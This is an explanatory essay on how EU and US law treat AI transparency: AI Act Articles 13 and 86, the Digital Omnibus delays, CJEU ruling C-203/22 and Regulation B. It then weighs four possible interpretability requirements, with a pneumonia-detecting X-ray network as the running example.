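Article 13 of the EU's AI Act applies to *high-risk* systems, which include many used in credit and medicine. The text as amended in July 2026, given in the European Commission's *Article 13*, requires providers to make a system "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. A *deployer* is an organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital. The provider's instructions must state the system's accuracy and known risks and, "where applicable", what it can do to help explain its output.

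The manufacturer of a network that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays could tell hospitals that scores above 0.8 were right in 90% of test cases, and that a radiologist should check every result. Article 13 of the EU AI Act doesn't mention internal representations. A hospital might argue that it can't interpret a score without knowing what evidence the network used, but the manufacturer could reply that the network has no explanation function, so the item on explaining outputs doesn't apply. The technical standards that could specify how much transparency is enough are late.

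Article 13 doesn't bind anyone yet, partly because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices.

The X-ray network could remain exempt even after the deadline. If the manufacturer sells the first unit before then, it can keep selling the same model until it significantly changes the design, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. By August 2027, the Commission must also specify where it will limit Article 13 and other requirements because product law already gives equivalent protection.

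Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of individual decisions. It covers most of the high-risk systems in Annex III, and applies when a deployer uses a system's output to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on someone who considers them harmful. The deployer must explain the role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision. A bank could probably comply by saying that a model scored the application, an employee reviewed the score, and low income counted most.

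artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date, which the Digital Omnibus left unchanged. But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so a bank could argue that the right has no effect before then. A patient generally couldn't use it to challenge a misread X-ray, because ordinary diagnostic devices fall under Annex I.

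### Explaining a refusal of credit

EU data protection law already applies to fully automated decisions. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. In the resulting judgment, C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that the company responsible for the assessment must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied", so that the customer can understand which personal data the company used and how (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

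This partly addresses a complaint Rudin made in 2018, when it was unclear whether the law required explanations to be faithful to the model. The words "actually applied" seem to exclude a simple rule that matches the model's decisions but relies on information the model does not use.

A company may be able to comply without looking inside a network. The court suggested telling customers how far different data would have changed the result. Suppose a customer scores 48 and needs 50. If the company runs the model again with a monthly income of €2,000 instead of €1,800 and the score rises to 51, it can truthfully tell the customer that the higher income would have been enough. The court also held that merely handing over an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation, so a complete diagram of the network's circuits might not be one either.

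If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see. Similarly, the manufacturer of a neural network that analyzes X-rays could show the network's weights to an auditor without publishing them.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people who are refused credit to the specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires these to be factors the lender actually considered. Under the official commentary, the lender needn't describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" can be enough. A lender using a neural network would still need a way to find the main factors, and SHAP and integrated gradients can identify different ones for the same refusal.

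None of these rules requires anyone to understand a network's internal representations. A company might study the representations to find a correct explanation, but its legal duty concerns the input data and the resulting decision.

### Frontier models

The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025, according to Holistic AI's *Article 113*. It requires technical documentation and, for the models that pose the greatest risks, evaluations, risk reduction and incident reports. Developers can meet these duties without being able to interpret their models.

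The Digital Omnibus comes closer to addressing model internals by strengthening the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body. For certain systems built on a company's own general-purpose model, the Office can order "access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems". This is a power to investigate, and the company can explain its systems only as far as it understands them.

Voluntary commitments don't establish an interpretability requirement. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which leading developers made at the 2024 Seoul summit, centre on risk thresholds, testing and published safety plans. Anthropic aims to detect most model problems through interpretability by 2027, but this is a research goal that no outside body enforces.

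### Four possible requirements for an X-ray network

A stricter law could set requirements for the network itself. These are four candidates, applied to the network that looks for pneumonia:

| Requirement | Who would check | What would count as failing |
|---|---|---|
| No black box where an equally accurate interpretable model exists | A laboratory that can train and test rival models | An interpretable rival comes within an agreed margin |
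| A minimum score for human understanding | A certifier that recruits independent radiologists | The radiologists predict the network's features too poorly |
| Explanations that pass tests by intervention | An auditor with access to the weights | A change to the network or the X-ray doesn't have the predicted effect |
| A published figure for the unexplained share | A regulator that can repeat the calculation | The figure is missing or wrong |

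### Banning black boxes that have an equal

Rudin proposes the first rule for certain high-stakes decisions and suggests that selling a black box when an equally accurate interpretable model exists could count as false advertising.

The rule has to define "equally", which is difficult. Suppose the black box detects 90% of pneumonia cases and a prototype network detects 89%. If a laboratory tests each on a separate set of 1,000 X-rays showing pneumonia, the margin of error for the difference is about 2.7 percentage points, so the two could be equally good. With 10,000 X-rays each, the margin falls to about 0.9 points and the black box appears slightly better. The rule therefore needs a tolerance, such as two points, and a minimum number of test cases. It also has to cover false alarms, since a network can detect more cases by flagging more people, including healthy ones.

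The law would also have to define "interpretable". A prototype network, for example, is still mostly opaque. If the definition excludes such networks, there may be no interpretable model accurate enough to trigger the ban, but if it includes them, complying with the ban might mean replacing one largely opaque network with another.

A manufacturer could formally comply by training a weak interpretable model and reporting that no interpretable model came close to the accuracy of its black box. This loophole is also the main weakness of Rudin's milder proposal, which would let companies sell a black box but require them to report how accurate interpretable methods were. Rudin expects the risk of criticism to make companies try properly, but critics can't easily build a better interpretable model without the manufacturer's medical data. An authority could give an independent team confidential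 access to the data. Rudin suggests paying for such work with lump sums to developers who release their models to the public.

### A score from independent evaluators

Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), in *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models*, argue that researchers have to measure, not infer, whether people can understand a model. They want certification to depend on independent human evaluators, "not the experts confirming what they already expect".

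A certifier could give radiologists an X-ray version of the clicking test that Colin and colleagues used on vision transformers, in which people predict where a feature will be active. In a pilot, the researchers found that testing more features stabilized a model's overall score more than repeating the test on each feature did. If the radiologists' time is limited, the certifier should therefore test many features a few times each.

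The law would have to specify whose understanding counts. Barez and colleagues warn that an explanation may make sense to interpretability researchers but not to experts in the subject, or the reverse. Human studies are expensive, so manufacturers would probably prefer an automatic score. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) gives a reason to reject such scores. In its audit of 3,735 measurements of people working with AI, standard metrics for explanations poorly predicted how clear people found the explanations or how confident they felt about their decisions. Clarity and confidence don't prove understanding either, so the pass mark should depend on whether people make correct predictions.

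Even passing the test honestly would not show that the network uses sound medical evidence. If the network relied on the word "portable" printed on some X-rays, radiologists could predict the location of that feature almost perfectly, which would raise the score. The test would help only if someone also had to report what the features were and judge whether they belonged in a diagnosis.

A manufacturer could also benefit from the way the test selects features. Colin and colleagues left out any feature active in more than 10% of image patches. If the network recognised portable machines by the overall brightness of their X-rays instead of the printed word, this rule could keep the brightness feature out of the test. The certifier would need a separate check for features spread across the image.

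### Explanations that pass tests by intervention

An auditor could base a test on the five conditions that Madsen and colleagues set out, for example by removing a concept and checking whether the pneumonia score falls as the explanation predicts. But a network that simply adds up concept contributions to get its score will always pass this test, even if its "cloudy lung" concept also responds to the word "portable" on the X-ray. To catch this, the auditor also has to edit the X-ray. If replacing the word with ordinary background lowers the concept's contribution from 3 to 1.2, the label "cloudy lung" is wrong, because the lungs haven't changed.

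The requirement would also have to specify who chooses the test cases, because a manufacturer that chose its own X-rays could pick ones without printed words. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability claims must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive to serve as evaluation. A law could apply this by making the manufacturer submit its claims before the auditor selects the X-rays, and by having a second laboratory repeat the tests.

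This requirement would leave the choice of design to developers. An ordinary network could meet it if its developers searched for explanations after training and found ones that passed the tests. The requirement would also need to set a minimum for how much the explanations cover. Otherwise, a manufacturer could submit one true but trivial claim, such as that a completely black image lowers the pneumonia score.

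### Reporting what remains unexplained

The mildest requirement would be for developers to publish how much of a prediction remains unexplained. This would let hospitals compare products without any product being banned. Madsen and colleagues already measure how much of Steerling-8B's output passes through its concepts rather than through the residual.

There are several possible figures for ordinary networks. Barez and colleagues list three for sparse autoencoders: how well they reconstruct the activations, how much of the loss they recover and how much variance they leave unexplained. A manufacturer free to choose would publish the most flattering figure, so the law would have to specify the calculation.

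Even a fixed calculation can mislead if opposite contributions cancel. Suppose the concepts in an X-ray network contribute +5 and −1.6 to a pneumonia score, and the unexplained parts contribute +4 and −3.4:

| Part | Contributions | Net | Total size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named concepts | +5, −1.6 | 3.4 | 6.6 |
| Unexplained | +4, −3.4 | 0.6 | 7.4 |
| Whole score | | 4.0 | 14.0 |

The unexplained share of the score is 15% by net contribution and 53% by total size. The second figure is more informative because the +4 and −3.4 might offset each other less closely on a slightly different X-ray, which might change the diagnosis. However, the second figure depends on how the calculation divides the unexplained part, so the law would have to specify that division too.

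An average can also hide the cases that matter most. If 5% of the score is unexplained for 990 X-rays and 90% for another ten, the average is still below 6%. The manufacturer would need to publish the distribution, and a hospital could then send the ten poorly explained cases to a second radiologist.
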